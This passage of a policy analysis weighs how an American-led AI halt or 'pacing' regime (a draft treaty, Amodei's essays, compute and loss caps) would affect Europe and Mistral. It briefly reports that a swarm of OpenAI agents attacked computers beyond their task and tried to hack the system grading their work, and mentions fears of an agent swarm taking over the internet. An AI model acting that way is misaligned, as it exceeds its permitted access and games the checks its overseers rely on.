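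A limit on training alone would not affect Europe's control over the models it already uses, but verification on this scale would. A hospital could still run Mistral Small 4 on four or so chips in its basement, but a bank with a hundred chips would have to put them in a monitored building. The draft also allows for devices that would let the treaty's governing council disable chips remotely if it could not verify their use. Both Washington and Beijing would have to agree before the council acted, so a remote shutdown is a less likely danger than the American order of June 2026. But it would stop even open-weight models running on European machines, which that order could not do.

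The treaty would also control the supply of chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but any sale of the machines that make them would need the agreement of the whole council. ASML would therefore need American and Chinese approval to sell one, even to a customer in another member country. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year.

### Research, and who decides

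Scher and colleagues dislike banning research but think a cap would fail without a ban. By the estimate they use, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run at the cap two years after the treaty began would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. A single discovery can bring more than a year's usual gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

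The draft restricts both improvements in training general-purpose models and methods of spreading training over many small sites. It also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them, because a data centre with better chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. This rule could cover the European chip designs that gigafactory bidders hope to phase in later, if they improved on existing chips. Drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks would stay legal, and Legora's work for lawyers probably would too.

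Treaty members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. American and Chinese officials might interview researchers who used to do it and place auditors in former AI companies. Arthur Mensch worries that Europe will lose the people who know how to train frontier models. Under the treaty, every country would stop teaching people to do this. After a decade or two, Europe might be less far behind in this skill, but only because it would have become rare everywhere.

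An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, and Scher and colleagues leave any further seats to negotiation. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to accept them, and any it adopted would take effect without a vote of the members. The technical body would also have to share everything it learned with the United States and China, but other members would not be entitled to all of it.

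Countries outside the treaty could expect sellers to refuse them AI chips, so the main benefit of joining is being allowed to own and use large clusters. Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements. Countries that refuse to join and start dangerous projects could face trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

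These threats follow from the reasoning behind the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. A European developer that stayed outside the treaty and kept improving its models would be one of the problems the treaty is meant to prevent.

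An appendix sketches how governments might get there in six stages, with no dates. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical path, not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and notify each other before very large training runs.
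3. They negotiate the limits and test the inspections, while other countries begin making commitments.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on its social and political effects.
6. They apply the solutions and allow superintelligence under continued safeguards.

European companies could train freely during the first three stages, subject to any commitments their governments had made. They would have a good reason to finish their largest models before the fourth.

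### Amodei's plan for pacing

Employees of several American AI companies have asked for something much milder. In July 2026, they signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list, gives 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 signatories worked elsewhere, so the letter is good evidence of opinion inside those four companies but little evidence of anyone else's.

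One signatory was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. On Saturday 12 September he called for an actual slowdown, which *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described as a rare case of rival laboratories agreeing on something so important. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the whole internet.

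Amodei proposes three steps, and says that companies and governments need not take them strictly in order.

The first step is to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step at once and wants governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

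In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. These companies would include Mistral if it counts as a frontier company.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies seek to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, with attention to how that coordination could be verified. This plan leaves an understanding between Washington and Beijing until last, and it may never be reached, whereas the treaty of Scher and colleagues begins with one.

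Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He also says that coordinated pacing would allow this without sacrificing the companies' commercial advantage or the American lead. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks of their treaty. Amodei's essay supports Europeans' suspicion that restraint is a way of protecting that lead, though pacing may not preserve it as he intends.

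Scher and colleagues were willing to leave inference largely unrestricted because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training. If Amodei is right to worry about faster progress in 2026, a treaty written today on the same reasoning might restrict the use of the strongest existing models. European customers could then lose some uses of AI that the 2025 draft would have allowed.

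### What pacing has meant so far

Outside evaluation has begun, but not all of the evidence is public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR, an independent evaluation group, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A European government reading the assessment therefore has to trust METR's judgement. It might still prefer that to trusting the company, but it would learn more if it had its own evaluators inside Anthropic.

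Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes publishing regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. The compute figures could help outsiders check a promise to slow down by showing whether the company had moved chips away from developing models. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

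On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself.

The speed limit is a waiting period before a developer uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

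If a company produces a new model every six months and each one helps to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by 8 percent at most, and a 90-day wait by about half. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models during the wait. A rule of this kind does not forbid selling the new model, so European customers might notice no delay from the wait itself.

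In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block the release of any model that presented unacceptable risks. He compares this to how the American aviation authority treats aircraft. The proposal uses compute to determine which models need testing, whereas the treaty uses it to determine which models nobody may train. A developer could still train a model of any size, but an American regulator might stop European customers from getting it.

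### Whether compute is the right yardstick

Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it. They chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute can also be detected. Intelligence agencies can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, from its buildings and electricity use.

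A fixed number of FLOP becomes a poorer guide to capability as methods improve. Even a low cap only sets the same limit on computation for every developer, so a company that has better methods and keeps them secret will get a better model out of the same 10^24 FLOP.

A cap without inspections would also be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues note that confident estimates of training compute exist for only some well-known models, because developers publish too little.

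*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to go past a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss over time, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by sharing Anthropic's.

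Loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of FLOP misses. It doesn't cover the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, so a company could stay within a loss limit and still make its models considerably more useful. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says that a complete pacing system would have to make up for its drawbacks as a limit. Loss also can't be determined from satellite images, and companies have rarely published it, so a foreign government would need to get the figures from the company or from evaluators inside it.

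### What American leadership could mean

The United States is not currently leading a halt. No American law or treaty stops companies from training more capable models, and neither Amodei's plan nor the treaty draft is government policy. The United States could lead a halt in several ways, which would bind Europe to very different degrees.

A treaty would bind European developers through their own governments. It would give Europe at least a formal chance to negotiate, although a government that rejected the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would risk losing its supply of chips. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. The staff letter of July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which is roughly what the early stages of the treaty plan call for. The need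 for this request suggests that little of the groundwork existed.

Congress could instead pass a domestic law. AI Futures Project published a plan that puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but it now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules. An American law would not forbid Mistral from training models in France. It would affect Europe through the models that American companies stopped developing or selling.

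The strictest bill of this kind is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. As its title indicates, the article argues that the ban would cover existing AI. If so, the bill would restrict existing models more than the treaty draft would, and European customers could lose access to American models they already use.

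The bill has not become law. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That would be closer to Amodei's speed limit, though Amodei wants to delay recursive self-improvement rather than ban it. Newsweek reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) that Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December. These are individual members' positions, and Congress has adopted none of them.

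The White House has taken a larger role in AI without trying to stop its development. Amodei welcomed an executive order by President Trump as an incremental step towards more government involvement, but wanted to go further. The Fable 5 order and the request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 concerned who could use finished models and left both companies free to train their next ones.

Washington has more practice with export controls than with any other form of leadership. By refusing to sell chips, the United States could slow developers abroad while its own companies carried on, but that would not be a halt. It could also enforce a common limit by supplying only countries that observed it. Amodei's June essay favours cooperation among democracies, with export controls and control of supply chains to keep authoritarian states out, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a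 Cold War playbook*. European countries would presumably be included. But because Mistral and the gigafactories rely on American chips, Washington would have a say in European training even if no European government had signed an agreement.

Finally, the American companies could agree on limits among themselves, with or without a law to permit it. Most of the movement since September has been here. Anthropic has adopted its waiting period and delayed a training run, and Pachocki has proposed common limits that each company would adopt individually. Mistral is not party to these promises and could ignore them. The American companies can also drop a voluntary promise whenever they choose, and a European government would have no legal means to enforce it.

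## The argument that a halt would preserve the American lead

A halt would leave the strongest existing models in American hands and forbid anyone to build stronger ones. The argument that this would keep Europe dependent runs as follows:

1. When the halt begins, the best models are American.
2. American companies may go on selling those models.
3. European developers may not train models as good.
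4. The American advantage in customers, data, income and staff lasts or grows.
5. Europe therefore depends on American models for as long as the halt lasts.

The conclusion follows from the four premises. But most of them are true only if the halt has certain terms, and whoever writes its rules chooses those terms.

### Who is ahead

It's hard to dispute that the best models are American, because Mistral's own results show it. When Mistral published the weights of its ML4 model in October 2026, it reported comparisons by Surge Code in which graders chose between two answers to the same programming request without knowing which model had written which. The graders preferred ML4 to three leading Chinese open-weight models in 56 to 64 percent of cases, but to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in only 22 percent.

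The best objection is that American models do not lead on every task. Mistral says ML4 scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing a real software vulnerability and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. A security agency might well prefer ML4 for this work. But Anthropic and OpenAI could relax those refusals even during a halt, so Europe could not count on keeping this lead.

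The starting date matters more to Mistral than that test does. A halt in the summer of 2026 would probably have interrupted ML4's training and left Mistral with its model from December 2025. Even a few weeks can make a difference. In the three weeks between ML4's preview on 6 October and the release of its weights, further training raised its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work done by typed commands, from 28 to 41 percent.

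### Whom each cap would bind

Whether European developers could train models as good as the American ones depends partly on the cap on training compute, and the proposed caps differ a thousandfold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which would make training illegal above a set amount of compute. Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10^25. Miotti and Aguirre, in separate proposals, set it at 10^27, with licensing or monitoring from 10^25.

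Outsiders have to estimate most developers' training compute. Epoch AI calculates it from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the time they ran. When it lacks those figures, it infers compute from the model's test scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries. American companies made 26 of them, Chinese companies four, Mistral two and Saudi Aramco one.

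The computing used to train Mistral's newer models has to be estimated roughly. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips but did not say for how long (Mistral, 2025). Each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a reasonable guess is that developers get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, the run passed 10^24 FLOP after ten days and would have needed more than three months to reach 10^25.

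Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training ML4 took roughly two months on 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips, while Mistral gives the number of chips as 3,800. Each chip does about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 percent utilization the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure could be half or double that.

The table lists these alongside Epoch AI's estimates and two from Scher and colleagues, for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B.

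| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Above 10^24 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes, barely | No |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | 6 × 10^24 if it took two months | Yes | Probably not | No |
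| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | About 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | No |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The evidence for 2026 is less detailed but comes from a developer. On 4 December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated its compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4 may therefore be too high, and so may the projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute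 thresholds?* (2025) of around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure covers both stages of training and that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still exceed 10^26.

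A cap of 10^24 would have stopped every model in the table and a cap of 10^27 would have stopped none, so a cap that stops the American leaders but leaves Mistral plenty of room would have to lie between them. Finding one looked possible on the 2025 figures, because Grok-3 took more than 20 times as much compute as Mistral Large 2, but it looks much harder after the Claude disclosure. To stop another Claude model of the usual size, a cap would have to be below 10^26, which is at most five times what ML4 took. If the typical Claude model used considerably less than that, a cap low enough to stop Anthropic might stop Mistral too.

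Efficient training also creates pressure for lower limits. backslashN calls the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because small unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers' models. The EU's AI Act already uses the same number to identify models with "systemic risks". Training above either threshold brings extra duties but remains legal. But negotiators who wanted a stricter cap would find 10^25 familiar, and Mistral first passed it in 2024.

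The same evidence is also the best objection to the claim that Europeans couldn't train models equal to American ones. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, Mistral could legally use as much compute to train a model as Anthropic used for most of its models this year. It would lack Anthropic's methods, and it could look for better ones only if the halt left research legal. With the cap that high, a ban on research would do more than the cap to keep Mistral behind.

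### What a gigafactory would be for

A gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, would train at 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second if the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4). Dividing each cap by this speed gives the time the site would need for the largest legal training run under that cap.

| Cap | Time to reach it | Runs of this size in a year |
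|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | About 1,260 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | About 126 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 12 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 9.5 months | 1 |

Scher and colleagues assume that each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work, which would cut the 7 hours to less than 3. On either assumption, nobody would build such a site to train one model under the lowest cap.

The site could do many small training runs instead. A hospital group might train a model to read scans, and an engineering firm might train one on its own designs. The site would reach the draft treaty's threshold for approval in about four minutes, so the number of applications inspectors can handle could limit it before its chips do.

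Most of the chips would probably do inference. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each fragment of text, so ML4, which has 49 billion active parameters, needs about 10^11 FLOP per fragment. Chips are usually less efficient at inference than at training. At 10 percent of full speed, the site could process about 100 million fragments per second, or 20,000 a day for each of the EU's 450 million inhabitants.

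That would be more than anyone needs for conversation, but AI agents need much more because they read files, try things and start again. In the coding tests that Mistral cites, models process several million fragments per task. At ten million fragments each, the site could complete about 900,000 such tasks a day, which a large economy could easily use. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for inference was growing much faster than supply.

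The gigafactories would therefore still be useful during a halt, but they would contribute almost nothing to Mensch's goal of being able to build a frontier model. If customers still preferred American models, operators would have a reason to rent their chips to the American companies.

Some proposals would restrict the sites more directly. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Miotti's proposal would forbid processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre's would forbid those above 10^20. If these limits applied to whole sites, a gigafactory of 100,000 chips would run at ten times Miotti's limit and at Aguirre's limit. The largest American sites would exceed the limits by more, so a limit on speed would take more computing power from the United States than from Europe.

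### How lasting early leads have been

Google entered internet search in 1998, after AltaVista and Yahoo, and overtook them within a few years because its results were better. It has kept the lead since. A US federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and found that it had handled about 89 percent of American searches in 2020. In 2021 Google paid more than $26 billion to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. Under a halt, a leading AI company would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs, and could spend some of the savings on similar deals.

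Cloud computing is less concentrated but no easier for European providers. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006 and was still the largest provider nearly two decades later. Microsoft entered in 2010 and became a strong second, partly because many companies already bought its office software. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group, and has since been stable. Moving a company's data and programs to another provider is slow and expensive. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will forbid providers to charge customers for switching, but most large customers will already be established with a provider by then.

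Europe lost a lead of its own in mobile phones. Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple introduced the iPhone. By 2014 it had sold its phone business to Microsoft, which spent heavily on a third operating system to compete with Apple's and Google's. That system failed, largely because too few developers wrote apps for it. A new system could win a large share of the market while the technology was changing, but it had little chance a few years later.

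Microsoft's web browser is the closest precedent for a leader that stopped developing its product. Microsoft released Internet Explorer 6 in 2001 and no major new version for the next five years. Internet Explorer kept more than 90% of the market for about the first three years, then began losing users to Firefox, and Google's Chrome eventually overtook it.

These leads ended because somebody built a better product. A halt would stop European companies from training a better general-purpose model, and so would remove the most common way of losing a lead. The best historical support for the argument is the browser case, which suggests that a leader can go years without improving its product and lose few customers, provided that nobody else improves theirs either.

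But AI models are easier to replace than a cloud provider or a phone system. A program that sends text to one model can often send it to another after a few days of testing, and the Mistral customer who moved to Chinese models did roughly this. Once an agent has a company's records, permissions and years of instructions, though, it may be as hard to replace as a cloud provider.

The other advantages would not last equally well. Income from existing models would continue. User data would lose much of its value, because its main use is training the next model. Companies could still use some of it for small amounts of further training and store the rest until the halt ended.

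The effect of a halt on staff is harder to predict. Mistral's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300, according to Franzen, and the American companies have many more. If research on general models became illegal, all these researchers would need other work, and some of the American companies' best researchers might join companies that build medical or industrial AI in the United States or Europe. If research stayed legal, American companies could use their income to keep their staff. The claim that the American advantage would persist therefore seems well founded for customers and income, but doubtful for data and staff.

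### What the leaders would lose

The halt would also stop American companies, which are growing faster than European ones. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would be more than six times today's by the middle of 2028, when the first gigafactories would only be opening. So without a halt, Europe could well fall further behind in compute.

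The argument's premises support the claim that Europe would remain dependent under a halt. But a halt would make Europe's position worse only if Europe would otherwise have caught up, or at least come closer. Mensch and the Commission hope it would, though the record on computing sites gives little reason to expect that soon.

A separate objection is that a halt could strand so much investment that American companies would lose their lead. Worldwide spending on AI equipment and buildings was approaching $1 trillion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and much of that money is a bet on models that don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues count costs to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks of their own treaty.

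However, most of the chips would keep their current use. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Adding the AI laboratories within Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half, and the rest already serves other purposes. If the three companies had used all their chips for training, which they didn't, and had then moved every one to inference, the compute available to everyone else would have grown by 25 to 43 percent. With demand rising as quickly as Epoch AI describes, the market could probably absorb that.

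The extra supply might affect European operators more than American ones. A hospital in Lyon would benefit from cheap inference from American sites, but a gigafactory operator that had borrowed to buy its chips would have to match the price. A treaty that also stopped the design of better chips would help whoever already owned many, chiefly the Americans, because no new generation would make their chips obsolete.

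A halt would damage share prices and research departments more than the computers. An AI company that depends on investors to pay its bills could fail if it had no next model to promise them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have other income and would be obvious buyers, which would keep the models American but leave them owned by fewer companies. Mistral would face the same loss of investors. Its expansion plans make sense mainly if it can train larger models or find many more customers for those it has.

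A halt would therefore probably cost American companies far more money than European ones, but European customers might still have no alternative to American suppliers.

### Three rules for existing models

The rules for models already above the cap when it takes effect matter as much as the cap's level. Negotiators could exempt all these models, withdraw them, or let others run them under licence. The table is based on a hypothetical cap of 10^24 FLOP.

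| | Exempt | Withdrawn above the cap | Licensed to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading closed American models | Stay on sale from their owners | Go out of use | European operators may run them too |
| Mistral Large 4 | Stays in use | Becomes illegal, though copies survive | Stays in use, with stronger competition |
| Europe's dependence on American models | Continues | Falls sharply, with worse AI for everyone | Falls for access and control, continues for building |

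The argument is strongest if an exemption is combined with a low cap, a combination that would work rather like a patent. Anthropic could keep selling its best model, and nobody else could legally make one like it. Unlike a patent, which lasts 20 years and requires its owner to publish the invention, the draft treaty has no fixed end and would not require Anthropic to publish anything.

Even here, the American companies would not have a monopoly, because the exemption also protects open-weight models. The bank in Milan would be behind only by the gap between its open-weight model and the best American one on the day the halt began, and further training could not widen that gap much. The 3,800 chips that trained ML4 would use up the draft treaty's allowance for further training in about seven hours, so the three weeks of extra training in October would very probably have broken the rule.

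Companies could still improve the software around a model, such as the tools an agent uses and the way it checks its work. The same model can score differently on a coding test depending on this software, as Franzen notes about Mistral's published results. European companies such as Legora could compete by improving it. For many customers, a slightly weaker model in a much better product would be good enough.

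Most of the argument depends on American companies being allowed to go on selling their existing models, which a rule requiring withdrawal would prevent. The rule would be easy to enforce on closed models, because their owners can switch them off. It would be much harder to enforce on open-weight models, so a bank that obeyed the law would lose ML4 while a less careful competitor kept it. European customers would also lose tools they already use, which few governments would welcome.

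The level of the cap would then determine which models each developer lost. At 10^26, withdrawal might affect only a few of the largest American models, and most of this year's Claude models would remain. At 10^25, Mistral would probably lose ML4 and keep Mistral Large 3. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B would also remain. Because the cap is based on compute rather than quality, developers with more efficient methods would keep better models. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a smaller American lead might well survive withdrawal.

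Licensing could mean requiring American companies to sell to everyone on equal terms. Europe would then formally have better access, but would still depend on servers that Washington could order shut. It could also mean requiring the companies to give copies of the weights to approved European operators, who could run the models in a gigafactory even if Washington ordered the companies to shut off access. The main objection is safety, because each additional site that holds the weights is another place from which someone could steal them, and the companies would have to trust each operator to keep the safeguards in place.

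Compulsory licences have a precedent. In 1956 the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation outside the telephone equipment industry, but none inside it, where Bell could still shut competitors out. A licence for existing AI models might have a similarly uneven effect in Europe. Legora could build on the models without fearing a sudden cut-off, while Mistral would have to sell ML4 to customers who could run Claude on the same European machines.

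## Europe's response to the September 2026 call to slow down

In September 2026 Europeans had an actual proposal against which to argue that restraint would protect the American lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it the same day. By the end of the following week, Mistral and the French finance minister had accused the Americans of acting in their own interest, while the president of the European Commission had endorsed the slowdown.

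Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down is the closest thing so far to a test of how Europe would receive an American-led halt. The test is imperfect because he asked companies to slow down, ruled out stopping, and had no government behind his plan. The reactions are therefore good evidence of what Europeans suspect, but little evidence of how a halt would affect Mistral.

### Who objected, and to what

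*Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, Reuters, 18 September 2026) collects most of the European objections. Some speakers thought the American companies were acting out of self-interest. Others feared the rules would hurt newcomers, or said that Europe had to catch up before it could think about slowing down.

| Who | Position | Complaint |
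|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Some incumbents want rules that favour them | Self-interest, harm to newcomers |
| Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton | The Americans want to keep others dependent on them | Self-interest |
| Roland Lescure, French finance minister | The leaders want everyone behind them to slow down | Self-interest |
| Ben Brooks, head of public policy at the German start-up Black Forest Labs | Thresholds would hold back open development | Harm to newcomers |
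| Clément Delangue, chief executive of the French-American company Hugging Face | It is time to accelerate, but with independent evaluators | Opposes slowing down at all |
| Germany's digital ministry | Stopping AI is unrealistic because Europe needs digital sovereignty | Catching up first |
| Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association | The debate is irrelevant to European firms | Catching up first |

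Delangue's position shows that it is possible to support part of Amodei's plan without supporting all of it. He rejected the slowdown but endorsed the plan's first step, putting outside evaluators inside AI companies.

The companies in the table have interests of their own. Mistral competes with Anthropic, Proton sells itself as an alternative to American services, and Hugging Face runs the best-known site for publishing open-weight models. Nearly everyone who commented in September represented a company, a government or a campaign group, so their statements are weak evidence of what European voters want.

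### The charge of self-interest

Auphan called the American proposal "totally self-serving". Lescure said he could clearly see the self-interest in staying in first place by making others slow down. Mistral was more careful in its statement: "Some incumbents are using this moment to consolidate their market position." The company added that the risks had been clear for months, thereby questioning the timing of the call while accepting that there is a danger.

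Amodei attributed the timing to faster progress since the summer and the attack by OpenAI's agents. Dave Karpf, an American academic who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei wrote and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has more to gain than most from every company keeping its current rank.

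The critics' best evidence comes from Amodei himself, who wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". A French minister who already suspects that the Americans want to stay ahead would read that as close to an admission.

Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* that American officials and some technology executives were arguing at the time that a slowdown could hand China an advantage. Amodei had to reassure them, and he may have used "commercial advantage" in a milder sense, to mean only that a company would not fall behind its closest rivals if they all slowed down together, which is the usual reason for coordinating.

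The remark is harder to reconcile with what Amodei wrote in August, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He said that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", and that this would hurt the frontier companies' business interests and help their challengers. But if the challengers gain ground, the leaders do sacrifice some commercial advantage. The leaders would avoid that only if the challengers also had to slow down or were too far behind to benefit. Mistral could fairly ask Amodei which of these outcomes he expects.

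The danger is real, and the attack by OpenAI's agents happened, regardless of who profits from pointing this out. Suspicion about motives is a good reason to read a proposal's terms closely and to want evidence from people outside the companies, but not to dismiss the evidence. Mistral also has a stake in the outcome, so anyone who ignored every interested party would have to ignore Mistral too.

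Anthropic's defenders can also point out that it promised to admit outside evaluators before any competitor had agreed to do the same. But a promise is evidence of sincerity only in proportion to the sacrifice it requires, and hosting a few evaluators requires very little of a company of Anthropic's size. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but observes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public".

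Anthropic's later waiting period and delayed training run were bigger sacrifices, which makes the purely selfish explanation less plausible than it looked in September. Still, a delay hurts a leading company less than one that is behind.

### Regulatory capture and rivals' costs

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Reuters that Amodei's proposals amounted to "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve themselves. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares it to drug companies designing an approval process for cheap generic drugs that is so expensive that none reach the market. Capture is hard to spot because a captured rule may still do some of the good its supporters promise, just as such an approval process could catch a few bad drugs.

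Economists have a related idea called raising rivals' costs, in which a company gains from a rule because the rule costs its competitors more than it costs the company. The company need not have written the rule, and the officials who did may have been honest.

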